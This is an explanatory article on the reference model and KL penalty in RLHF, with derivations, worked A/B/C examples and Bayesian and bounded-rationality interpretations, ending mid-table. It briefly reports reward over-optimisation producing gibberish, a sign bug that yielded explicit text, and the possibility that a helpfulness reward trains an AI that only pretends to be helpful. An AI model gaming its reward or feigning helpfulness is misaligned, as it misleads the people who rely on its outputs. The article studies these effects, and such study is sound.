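# The Normative Role of the Reference Model in Preference Fine-Tuning

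## What is the reference model, and what does the KL penalty do?

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model so that its responses better match what people say they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During this training, most developers keep a frozen copy of the model from an earlier stage, called the reference model, and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it. The penalty is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular way to restrain the optimisation and finds it in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

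Engineers generally describe the penalty as a way to keep training stable. It also determines how far people's preferences can change the model's behaviour, and which behaviour prevails where those preferences are weak.

### From raw text to a trained policy

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a pretrained or base model. A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

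Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the base model behave more like an assistant. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate those answers, producing the SFT model. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

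Then come comparisons. Annotators look at two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer; InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts here. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), and the usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

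Annotators should split evenly between two responses with equal rewards. A reward gap of 1 means that they prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

In the last stage, the model being trained produces responses to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts probability towards the high-scoring responses. Researchers call the model at this stage a policy, written π, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

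The SFT model usually has four roles in this pipeline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how it generates the answers that annotators compare, its weights initialise the policy and often the reward model, and a frozen copy serves as the reference. A developer could use different models for these roles, for example by starting training from one model and penalising distance from another.

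### The objective and its solution

With the prompt x left out for readability, policy training tries to find the π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses that π generates. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, and the divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The penalty strength β is an exchange rate: one nat of divergence costs β units of reward.

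Developers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence by sampling a response from the policy, computing the log-probability of each token under both models, and adding up the differences. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this estimate, the plain log-ratio, gives the correct gradient when developers subtract it from the reward. If they add it directly to the training loss instead, its gradient averages out to zero as long as the policy trains on its own fresh samples, so the penalty exerts no systematic pull towards the reference, whatever the value of β.

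The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write out J and take −β outside the sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y)·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. The bracket in J therefore equals log(π(y)/π\*(y)) − log Z, and

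J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π\*) + β·log Z.

The last term does not depend on π. The divergence before it is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. It is called the tilted policy because it is the reference distribution tilted towards high reward.

The ratio between any two responses shows most plainly what the reference contributes:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

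The final odds are the reference model's odds times a factor from the reward. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which is the basis for treating the reference model as a prior.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies A's probability by 1, B's by e ≈ 2.72 and C's by e² ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and their sum Z is 1.75. Dividing each product by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

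| Penalty strength | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ (the reference itself) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

If the rewards are right in the Bradley–Terry sense, people choose C over A 88% of the time. Yet at β = 1 the optimal policy produces A nearly twice as often as C, because the reference model produces A 14 times as often as C. B overtakes A when β drops below about 0.97, C overtakes A below 0.76, and C becomes the most common response only below 0.62. The annotators choose neither β nor these thresholds.

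As β grows without bound, the policy approaches the reference model and the comparisons have no effect. As β shrinks to zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. If two responses tie for the highest reward, the limit divides the probability between them in the same ratio as the reference model does. Even a very small penalty therefore makes the reference determine the split, whereas with β exactly zero any split would be equally good.

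### Why a value of β means little on its own

Rewards affect the solution only through r/β, so rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 give exactly the β = 1 row of the table. If a paper reports β = 0.1 but not the scale of its rewards, readers can therefore tell little about how strongly the penalty kept the trained model close to the reference model.

Adding a constant to every reward, by contrast, changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even when the constant differs from prompt to prompt. But the preference data do determine the reward's scale, which reflects how consistently annotators choose. Doubling the reward gap between two responses from 2 to 4, for example, raises the predicted win rate from 88% to 98%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, are therefore wrong to call the Bradley–Terry reward "scale-free".

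Developers then often rescale the rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first paper to apply the full recipe to a large pretrained language model, normalised rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes only shifting the rewards so that human-written summaries score 0 on average. Because a shift leaves the spread of the rewards unchanged, the same β weights the KL penalty differently against the reward in the two papers.

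On the first of these scales, a small β implies a very large tilt. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.1, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training may not get that far. Ziegler and colleagues also ran a test task with a known reward, which let them estimate the optimum. The trained policies fell well short of it after the usual number of samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

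The alternative is to fix a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their text-continuation tasks because runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at different distances from the reference. They set a target of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and a controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. A KL budget τ, which is a hard limit on the divergence, works similarly. Its optimum is also a tilted policy, and in the example a budget of 0.25 nats selects the β = 1 row. A divergence in nats does not depend on the units of reward, but it does depend on length, and 10 nats over a 24-token continuation is a much larger change per token than 10 nats over two pages. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that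 practice has since returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty at all in many recipes for reasoning models.

### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called the reverse KL and averages over the policy's responses, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, with the distribution of example answers in place of π_ref.

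A policy that always produces C has a reverse KL of log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Its forward KL is infinite because it never produces A or B. If there is a fourth response, D, to which the reference gives probability zero, any policy that ever produces D has an infinite reverse KL, however much people like D, while its forward KL can stay small. So under the standard penalty, a policy can stop producing the reference's most likely responses, but it cannot start producing responses to which the reference gives zero probability.

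Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, build their argument on this asymmetry. As a desirable response's reference probability approaches zero, its penalised reward falls towards minus infinity, regardless of the reward model's score. They concede that real models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty doesn't rule such responses out, but it can still be very large. With β = 1, a response whose reference probability is one in a billion needs a reward lead of about 21 to match the penalised reward of a response that the reference produces almost always. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of 5 already means that people prefer the higher-scoring response more than 99% of the time.

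### Three common confusions

The reference is usually the SFT model rather than the raw base model, so it already reflects the choices of whoever wrote and selected the SFT example answers. However, Shah and colleagues use the initial model of each run as the reference when they train on mathematics problems, and for one of their runs that is a base model. Lambert mentions earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints as another option. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) considered that option but rejected it because the model had lost variety over successive rounds and had come to favour summaries with one particular opening. It instead used the latest supervised model each time, both to start training and to compute the penalty. Such deliberate choices seem to be uncommon. Cha and Cho complain that researchers study how to penalise departures from the reference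 but take the reference itself as given.

The KL penalty against the reference model can also be confused with a restraint within Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. PPO's restraint sometimes takes the form of a KL penalty with a coefficient called β. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a version that halves or doubles β after each update to hit a target, as well as a clipping rule that performed better. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the now common interpretation that both methods limit the change between successive policies. They compare the new policy with the one just before the update, so the comparison point changes during training.

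A penalty towards a fixed reference changes the policy that training converges to, whereas a limit on step size affects how training gets there. In the A/B/C example, tilting the reference once at β = 2 gives (0.56, 0.33, 0.11). If each result becomes the reference for the next tilt, four tilts in total give (0.13, 0.35, 0.52), the same as a single tilt at β = 0.5. With further tilts, the probability of C approaches 1. A PPO run can use both restraints at once, but only the penalty towards a fixed reference makes the original model a lasting default.

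The last confusion is about direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss has no penalty term, and a reader might conclude that the reference has gone. It has not. Rearranging the tilted policy gives r(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the Z term cancels, and the loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l is

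−log σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

DPO's implicit reward is β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). In the example at β = 1, this is −0.56 for A, 0.44 for B and 1.44 for C, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 shifted down by log Z. DPO therefore measures success as improvement relative to the reference. If the reference puts the odds of C against A at 1 to 14, a policy that makes them equally likely counts as having learned a strong preference for C. Unlike the explicit penalty, DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimum, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, and nothing in it actively holds the policy near the reference during training. When the SFT model that generated the comparison data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference to imitate the preferred responses, so annotators' choices shape the reference as well as the policy's departures from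 it.

### Where the penalty came from

The fixed reference model is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small networks on melodies and on text descriptions of molecules, froze a copy of each, and then used reinforcement learning to reward following the rules of music theory or producing drug-like properties. They wanted to preserve what the networks had learned from data and to keep their outputs varied. They fully trusted neither the data nor their hand-made rewards, so they wanted a trade-off between the two. They contrasted their fixed prior policy with an earlier method that penalised distance from the previous iterate and so still solved the original reward problem. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to chatbots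 that learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations. Without new conversations to correct it, such a chatbot tends to overvalue replies about which it has little data, and the penalty steers it back to realistic ones.

Ziegler and colleagues kept the concerns about variety and about the range in which the reward model is valid, and added a third. In their style tasks, the penalty was part of the task's definition, because annotators judged only style and the reference model was there to supply coherence and relevance. When they removed the penalty from a positive-sentiment task, the model produced strings of repeated words that the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. A bonus for variety alone did not help. Ouyang and colleagues gave a narrower reason for the penalty in InstructGPT. It was meant to limit over-optimisation, where a higher score from the reward model no longer means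 a better response. Even with the penalty, performance fell on several public benchmarks until they mixed pretraining updates into the training.

### Two different questions

Most of these reasons address the engineering question of whether the penalty helps training. Experiments can settle that for a given task, and the gibberish is good evidence that the models of 2019 needed some anchor. The normative question is what justifies using this particular model as the default. Suppose a second, equally fluent SFT model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. It would guard against gibberish just as well, but with the same rewards and β = 1, the tilted policy becomes (0.01, 0.12, 0.88). C's share rises from 21% to 88% although nobody's preferences have changed.

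A bug in the work of Ziegler and colleagues also shows that keeping a model's text fluent is different from keeping its content acceptable. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in a way that still pulled the model towards natural language. Overnight, the model learned to produce sexually explicit text from any starting point, while the penalty kept that text fluent.

The literature suggests four normative roles for the reference model. It may be a prior, summarizing what was reasonable to believe about good responses before seeing the comparisons. It may be the starting policy of an agent with limited resources, who must use some of them to depart from it. It may guard against errors in the reward model, which is least reliable far from the responses it was trained on. Or it may be a status quo that deserves some deference simply because it is already in place.

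## Is the reference model a prior?

In Bayesian inference, a prior is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that preference fine-tuning has this structure. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. If this is right, the default needs little further defence, since anyone who learns from evidence must start from a prior.

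### Collapse without a penalty

The argument begins with the case where β is zero and all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, as in the last row of the earlier table. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that neither a faulty reward nor poor exploration causes it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were the best, they would not want the model to produce only that response.

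The forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* includes an example in which a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Infinitely many sentences qualify and repeating the word earns no extra reward, yet the model ended up with a narrow range of texts that repeated "Paris" as often as possible. The objective allows a varied policy when so many responses tie for the highest reward, so the narrowing must have come from the training process and isn't strictly the collapse that the mathematics predicts.

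One commenter on the forum version rejected the premise, arguing that the best action is not random. On this view, a developer who wants ten different drafts should reward variety directly, because staying close to web text is "more of a hack". The reply was that this depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Both sides seem right about their own case. A model that always gives the same correct answer to a sum loses little, but one that always writes the same poem is much less useful. This difference depends on what people want from sums and poems, which can't be derived from Bayes' rule.

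### The penalty as inference

Korbak and colleagues derive the penalty from a framework called control as inference, which treats choosing an action as inferring which action an optimal agent would have taken. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means "optimal", and define its probability through the reward. Their derivation sets β = 1; for any β it reads

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β), with r(y) never above zero.

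Taking the reference model as the prior over y, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = P(O = 1).

This is the tilted policy. Nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference gets round such problems by searching for the nearest distribution that a model can represent. For any policy π,

log P(O = 1) = log Σ_y π(y)·[π_ref(y)/π(y)]·exp(r(y)/β) ≥ E_π[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref) = J(π)/β.

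The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π\*), as in the earlier derivation, so raising J moves the policy towards the posterior.

In the earlier example, subtracting 2 from every reward meets the condition that r is never above zero. At β = 1, the likelihoods of A, B and C are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the posterior probabilities are still 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

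### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating modelling, which means deciding what distribution the model ought to have, from inference, which means approximating that distribution. A developer can fail at modelling by choosing a target that doesn't capture what people want, or at inference by approximating a good target poorly. The target doesn't have to come from a scalar reward. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target can be the reference model's distribution with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A developer can also reach a target without reinforcement learning, by sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable responses.

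*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface and so can't retrain. The method treats the unmodified model as the prior and runs several attempts at a task in parallel. It periodically drops the attempts that a small learned value function scores badly and duplicates those it scores well. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, this beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method. The posterior is therefore a usable target even without training a policy. But the experiments measure task success, so they don't establish whether the prior should have had the weight it was given.

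Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. It doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also take the reward model as given, while noting that annotators in two prominent projects agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Such low agreement makes it doubtful that there is a single truth for the evidence to reveal.

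### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, take the prior more literally. They picture a pretrained model as predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the procedure that collects text from the internet. A prompt conditions the model on certain words having appeared. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty can condition it on a less direct observation, such as "a text that meets these criteria". The penalty strength sets the size of the update, and with no penalty the update is infinite, as if the observation were certain.

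They call the claim that this describes real training the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", and consider it plausible but uncertain. Training might instead produce an agent that pursues reward. Even if the hypothesis holds, the reward may not determine which condition the model has adopted. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". They add that fine-tuned models often get stuck on one high-reward way of responding and neglect others equally good, which departs from the limit that Korbak and colleagues describe.

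### Is the reward evidence?

The equation has the form of Bayes' rule, but that does not establish that the Bayesian names fit its parts. The name is easier to doubt for the second factor than for the first.

Preference fine-tuning uses an ordinary likelihood, the Bradley–Terry model, in the earlier step of fitting the reward model to observed choices. But nobody observes O = 1. Korbak and colleagues stipulate its probability, and they acknowledge that exponentiating is only one way to turn the reward into a distribution.

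*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) starts with a desired distribution and defines a reward that is positive wherever the reference gives too little probability and negative wherever it gives too much. The penalised optimum is then exactly the desired distribution. More generally, the reward β·log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) makes any target p the "posterior", provided p gives no probability to responses the reference rules out. Almost any policy is therefore a posterior of almost any reference under some reward, so the formula is not enough to justify treating a particular reference as a prior.

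Hubinger and colleagues suggest fixing this by building the reward from a real probability. People estimate how likely a response is to have some property, and the logarithm of their estimate becomes the reward. Suppose the estimates for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At β = 1 the optimum is (0.29, 0.52, 0.19), which is exactly what conditioning on the property would give. At β = 0.1, however, each estimate is raised to the tenth power, as if one judgement were ten independent ones, and C's share rises to 99%.

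Raising a likelihood to a power is called tempered, or generalised, Bayesian updating. It is a respectable statistical practice that doesn't require a literally correct model of the evidence, and it is probably the best defence of exp(r/β) when the reward is not a log-probability. But statisticians mostly use powers below 1, to discount evidence they don't fully trust, whereas a β below 1 amplifies the evidence. Anyone using this defence also has to justify their choice of power, and Korbak and colleagues say their view gives little guidance on that choice.

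If the rewards keep their Bradley–Terry scale, β = 1 also has a natural reading, though Korbak and colleagues don't offer it. A person picks one response from a very large batch drawn from the reference model, with chances proportional to exp(r), which is how Bradley–Terry extends to choices among many options. In the example, the person picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The evidence here is a real event, the person's choice. But the reference model is now a menu that determines how often each response is on offer, and nobody has to believe that the frequent responses are better.

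### More comparisons never outweigh the reference

A Bayesian prior normally matters less as independent evidence accumulates, but the reference model's influence doesn't shrink in this way when β is fixed. This follows from the formulas, although Korbak and colleagues don't discuss it.

Suppose that people prefer C to A in the example 88% of the time. The reference model favours A by 14 to 1. We can compare the optimal policy at β = 1 with a Bayesian who starts with odds of 14 to 1 that people generally prefer A, and who considers only two hypotheses, that 88% of choices favour C or that 88% favour A. Each choice of C multiplies the Bayesian's odds that people generally prefer C by about 7.4, and each choice of A divides them by the same number.

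| Comparisons | Choices of C | Estimated reward gap | Policy's odds of C to A | Bayesian's odds that people prefer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 630,000 |
| 100 | 88 | 1.99 | 0.52 | about 10⁶⁵ |
| 10,000 | 8,808 | 2.00 | 0.53 | over 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ |

Ten comparisons are enough to overwhelm the Bayesian's prior. But the policy's odds of C against A settle at 0.53, so A stays nearly twice as common as C however many people vote. More comparisons make the estimate of the reward gap more accurate without making the gap larger. Developers would have to make β inversely proportional to the number of comparisons for the data to accumulate as they do for the Bayesian.

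Theorists build the reference model into their definition of success. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), for instance, sets the goal of learning from n comparisons a policy that maximises the penalised objective. A method that fully meets this goal converges on the tilted policy, which still depends on the reference model.

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes alignment as a continual process in which "today's posterior" becomes "tomorrow's prior". This answers part of the objection, because the original reference does lose influence if each tilted policy becomes the next reference, as in the earlier example of repeated tilts. But this is proper Bayesian updating only if each round brings new evidence, since tilting three times on the same comparisons counts them three times.

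A better defence starts from the single variable O in the original derivation. With a medical test, trials on more patients improve the estimate of the test's reliability but don't change how common the disease is. If the odds that a patient has the disease are 1 to 14, and a positive result is 7.4 times as likely in the sick as in the healthy, one positive result raises the odds to 0.53 to 1, whether the trials enrolled a hundred patients or a million. On this reading, the comparisons correspond to the trials, O = 1 to the one positive result, and the reference model to the base rate, so more comparisons should not reduce the reference model's influence.

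I find this the most convincing way to keep the word "prior".

But it works only if the base rate measures the right thing. The prevalence of a disease is the frequency of the condition that the test detects, whereas π_ref(y) is the frequency with which a model writes y.

### A prior over what?

A pretrained model predicts which text will occur, whereas a prior suited to the normative job would give the probability that a response is good. These probabilities can differ greatly. If most people who write about a topic repeat the same misconception, a good predictor gives that misconception a high probability. Korbak and colleagues open their paper by describing the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty that models pick up from their training text.

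This is no objection for Hubinger and colleagues, because they want a predictor, and a prior over text is the right kind of prior for predicting what a careful researcher would write next. Treating the reference model as a prior for an assistant requires the extra premise that common text tends to be good text. Korbak defends a similar premise in his thesis. He argues that internet text carries much information about implicit human preferences, and that a model that stays close to it is more likely to act in ways people can understand. He grants that human text would be a liability if we had the right reward, but doubts that we will ever be certain of having it. That doubt can justify caution about the reward even if frequency is a poor guide to quality.

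Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap between how probable an answer is and how good it is, since the SFT model imitates answers that people tried to write well. But its probabilities still reflect how often people would write each answer. An excellent answer that few contractors would think of gets a low probability, and an answer that can be worded in a thousand equally good ways has its probability split among them.

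Even a true prior over which response is best would not lead to the tilted policy. Suppose the posterior probability of being the best response were 0.40 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.21 for C. Someone who wanted to give the best response as often as possible would give A every time. Sampling A only 40% of the time makes sense if the distribution is the goal, which raises the commenter's complaint about randomness again.

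### Prior and evidence from the same source

The reward model often starts from the same pretrained weights as the policy, or from closely related ones. Its scores may therefore reflect some of the reference model's tendencies, and the optimum would then count those tendencies twice.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus c·log π_ref(y), so that it slightly favours responses that are likely under the reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)·exp(r(y)/β). With β = 1 and c = 0.5, the reference model's 14-to-1 ratio of A to C has the effect of a 52-to-1 ratio, and A ends up seven times as common as C instead of twice as common. A smaller β increases the extra exponent, c/β, but also strengthens the effect of the true reward.

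Human comparisons should correct such a leaning where they are plentiful. It is more likely to survive where comparisons are scarce, which is also where a Bayesian would most want the prior to be separate from the evidence.

Developers could deliberately reduce the reference's weight by adding a training bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum for a bonus of strength η. The reference's exponent drops from 1 to β/(β + η), and β + η replaces β in the reward term. With β and η both set to 0.5, C becomes about twice as common as A in the example. The prior's weight is therefore adjustable too, and Bayes' rule, which fixes it at 1, no longer explains the choice of weight.

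### Does the prior preserve diversity?

Korbak and colleagues say their view explains how penalised training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. The main result of GX-Chen and colleagues undercuts the claim about diversity. They find that, under common settings, even a policy that solved the penalised problem perfectly would have little diversity.

Small differences in reward are one cause. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the better one is about 10⁴³ times as likely in the optimum. In the A/B/C example, the reference has an entropy of 0.75 nats, while the optimum has 1.06 nats at β = 1 and only 0.002 at β = 0.1. Having a prior doesn't guarantee that the optimum is diverse, because that depends on how β compares with the gaps in reward.

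A different problem arises when responses earn equal rewards, because they keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. In mathematics training, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, so a correct answer that was 15 times as common as another stays 15 times as common. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by prompting a small language model to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with equal reward for either. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the base model. The theory explains the preference for 1 better than it explains the collapse. With equal rewards, the optimum should keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the training process must be part of the reason some runs settled on 2.

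*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reverse KL's tendency to seek out a single peak, and proposes an approximation to the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this common intuition comes from fitting very simple distributions, such as one bell curve, to complicated ones. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. This fits the formula well, since β determines whether the penalty is strong enough to counter that pressure.

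*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that a KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, provided the reference gives every option some probability. The paper calls this preventing mode collapse, which appears to contradict the argument above. But the result still allows a response's probability to fall to 10⁻⁴³, and no user will ever see a response that unlikely.

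None of this refutes the Bayesian identity, since a posterior should be narrow when the evidence is strong. But Korbak and colleagues objected to collapse even when the reward is perfect, and their own target nearly collapses when β is small.

GX-Chen and colleagues try to restore diversity by removing the reference's influence over the choice between good responses. They set a threshold for a good response and adjust the rewards above it to cancel the differences in reference probability. The optimum then gives all good responses the same probability, while the reference keeps its usual influence over the rest. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often. The gain was less clear on open-ended questions. With the reverse KL, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the margin of error.

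## Is the reference the starting point of an agent with limited resources?

The Bayesian reading depends on the premise that common text tends to be good text. Another reading of the same formula doesn't require this premise. It describes an agent that starts with habits and deliberates before acting. Deliberation takes time and energy, so the agent stops before it has found the best action and ends up somewhere between its habits and the ideal. The reference model represents the habits, and the KL penalty represents the time and energy spent deliberating.

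The idea that the reference is a limited agent's starting point belongs to the study of bounded rationality, which concerns decisions made with limited time, memory or computing power. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) describes the reference distribution as an "initial default policy" and offers the trade-off between reward and KL divergence as a normative criterion, a standard for how a limited agent ought to choose.

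### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, begin with an agent that narrows a starting set of possibilities S down to a target set T. They place three requirements on the cost of doing so:

- The cost depends only on the probability of T given S, through some continuous function f.
- Costs add up. Narrowing S to an intermediate set and then to T costs as much as going straight to T.
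- A less probable target costs more.

If the first step has probability p and the second has probability q, the direct route has probability pq, so the first two requirements give f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Setting p = q = 1 shows that f(1) = 0, so standing still is free. Let c be the cost of halving the possibilities. Then cutting them to a quarter costs 2c and to an eighth 3c, and a step that has to be repeated to achieve one halving costs c/2. Carrying on like this fixes f at every fractional power of one half, and continuity fills the gaps. The only function that fits is

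f(p) = −β·log p,

with β positive because of the third requirement. Ortega and colleagues write the constant as 1/α, so their α is 1/β.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, motivate the logarithm physically. Confining a gas molecule to a fraction p of its box takes work equal to −kT·ln p, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat, which is far too little to matter in training a language model. Ortega and Braun allow other devices to have much larger conversion factors, but then the physics no longer determines β.

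*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) points out that many measures of uncertainty rise as an agent narrows its options, and that the additivity requirement distinguishes KL divergence from the others.

### Deliberation as search

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the cost with a search in which the agent draws possibilities at random from S until one lands in T. If T has probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, so the cost is β times the natural logarithm of the expected number of draws. The cost is 3.0β for a target that takes 20 draws on average and 6.0β for one that takes 400.

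An agent's electricity bill depends on the number of draws, though, and that number doesn't satisfy the additivity requirement. If the agent narrows its options in two steps, each with probability 1/10, searching directly for the final target takes 100 draws on average, while searching in two stages takes 20, or 10 per stage. The logarithmic cost is the same either way because it measures how far the agent has narrowed its options, not how much work the narrowing took.

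To get from sets to policies, Ortega and colleagues let each response y fill a share π_ref(y) of the starting set. Deliberation keeps a fraction a(y) of each share, and they define reward through that fraction: r(y) = β·log a(y) plus a constant. If the agent keeps the best response whole, the constant is the highest reward, r_max. The total share kept is p = Σ_y π_ref(y)·a(y), and the resulting policy is π(y) = π_ref(y)·a(y)/p. Taking logarithms gives

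log p = log a(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Averaging over π and multiplying by β then gives

β·log p = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − r_max.

The first two terms on the right are the fine-tuning objective J(π). Ortega and colleagues call this quantity the free energy, by analogy with physics. As before, the tilted policy maximises it when the rewards are fixed and π can vary.

The derivation also gives the agent a way to sample from the tilted policy without computing it. The agent draws a response from the reference, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and otherwise draws again. In the earlier example with β = 1, it accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always, and needs 4.2 draws on average.

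| Penalty strength | Average draws | Average reward | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
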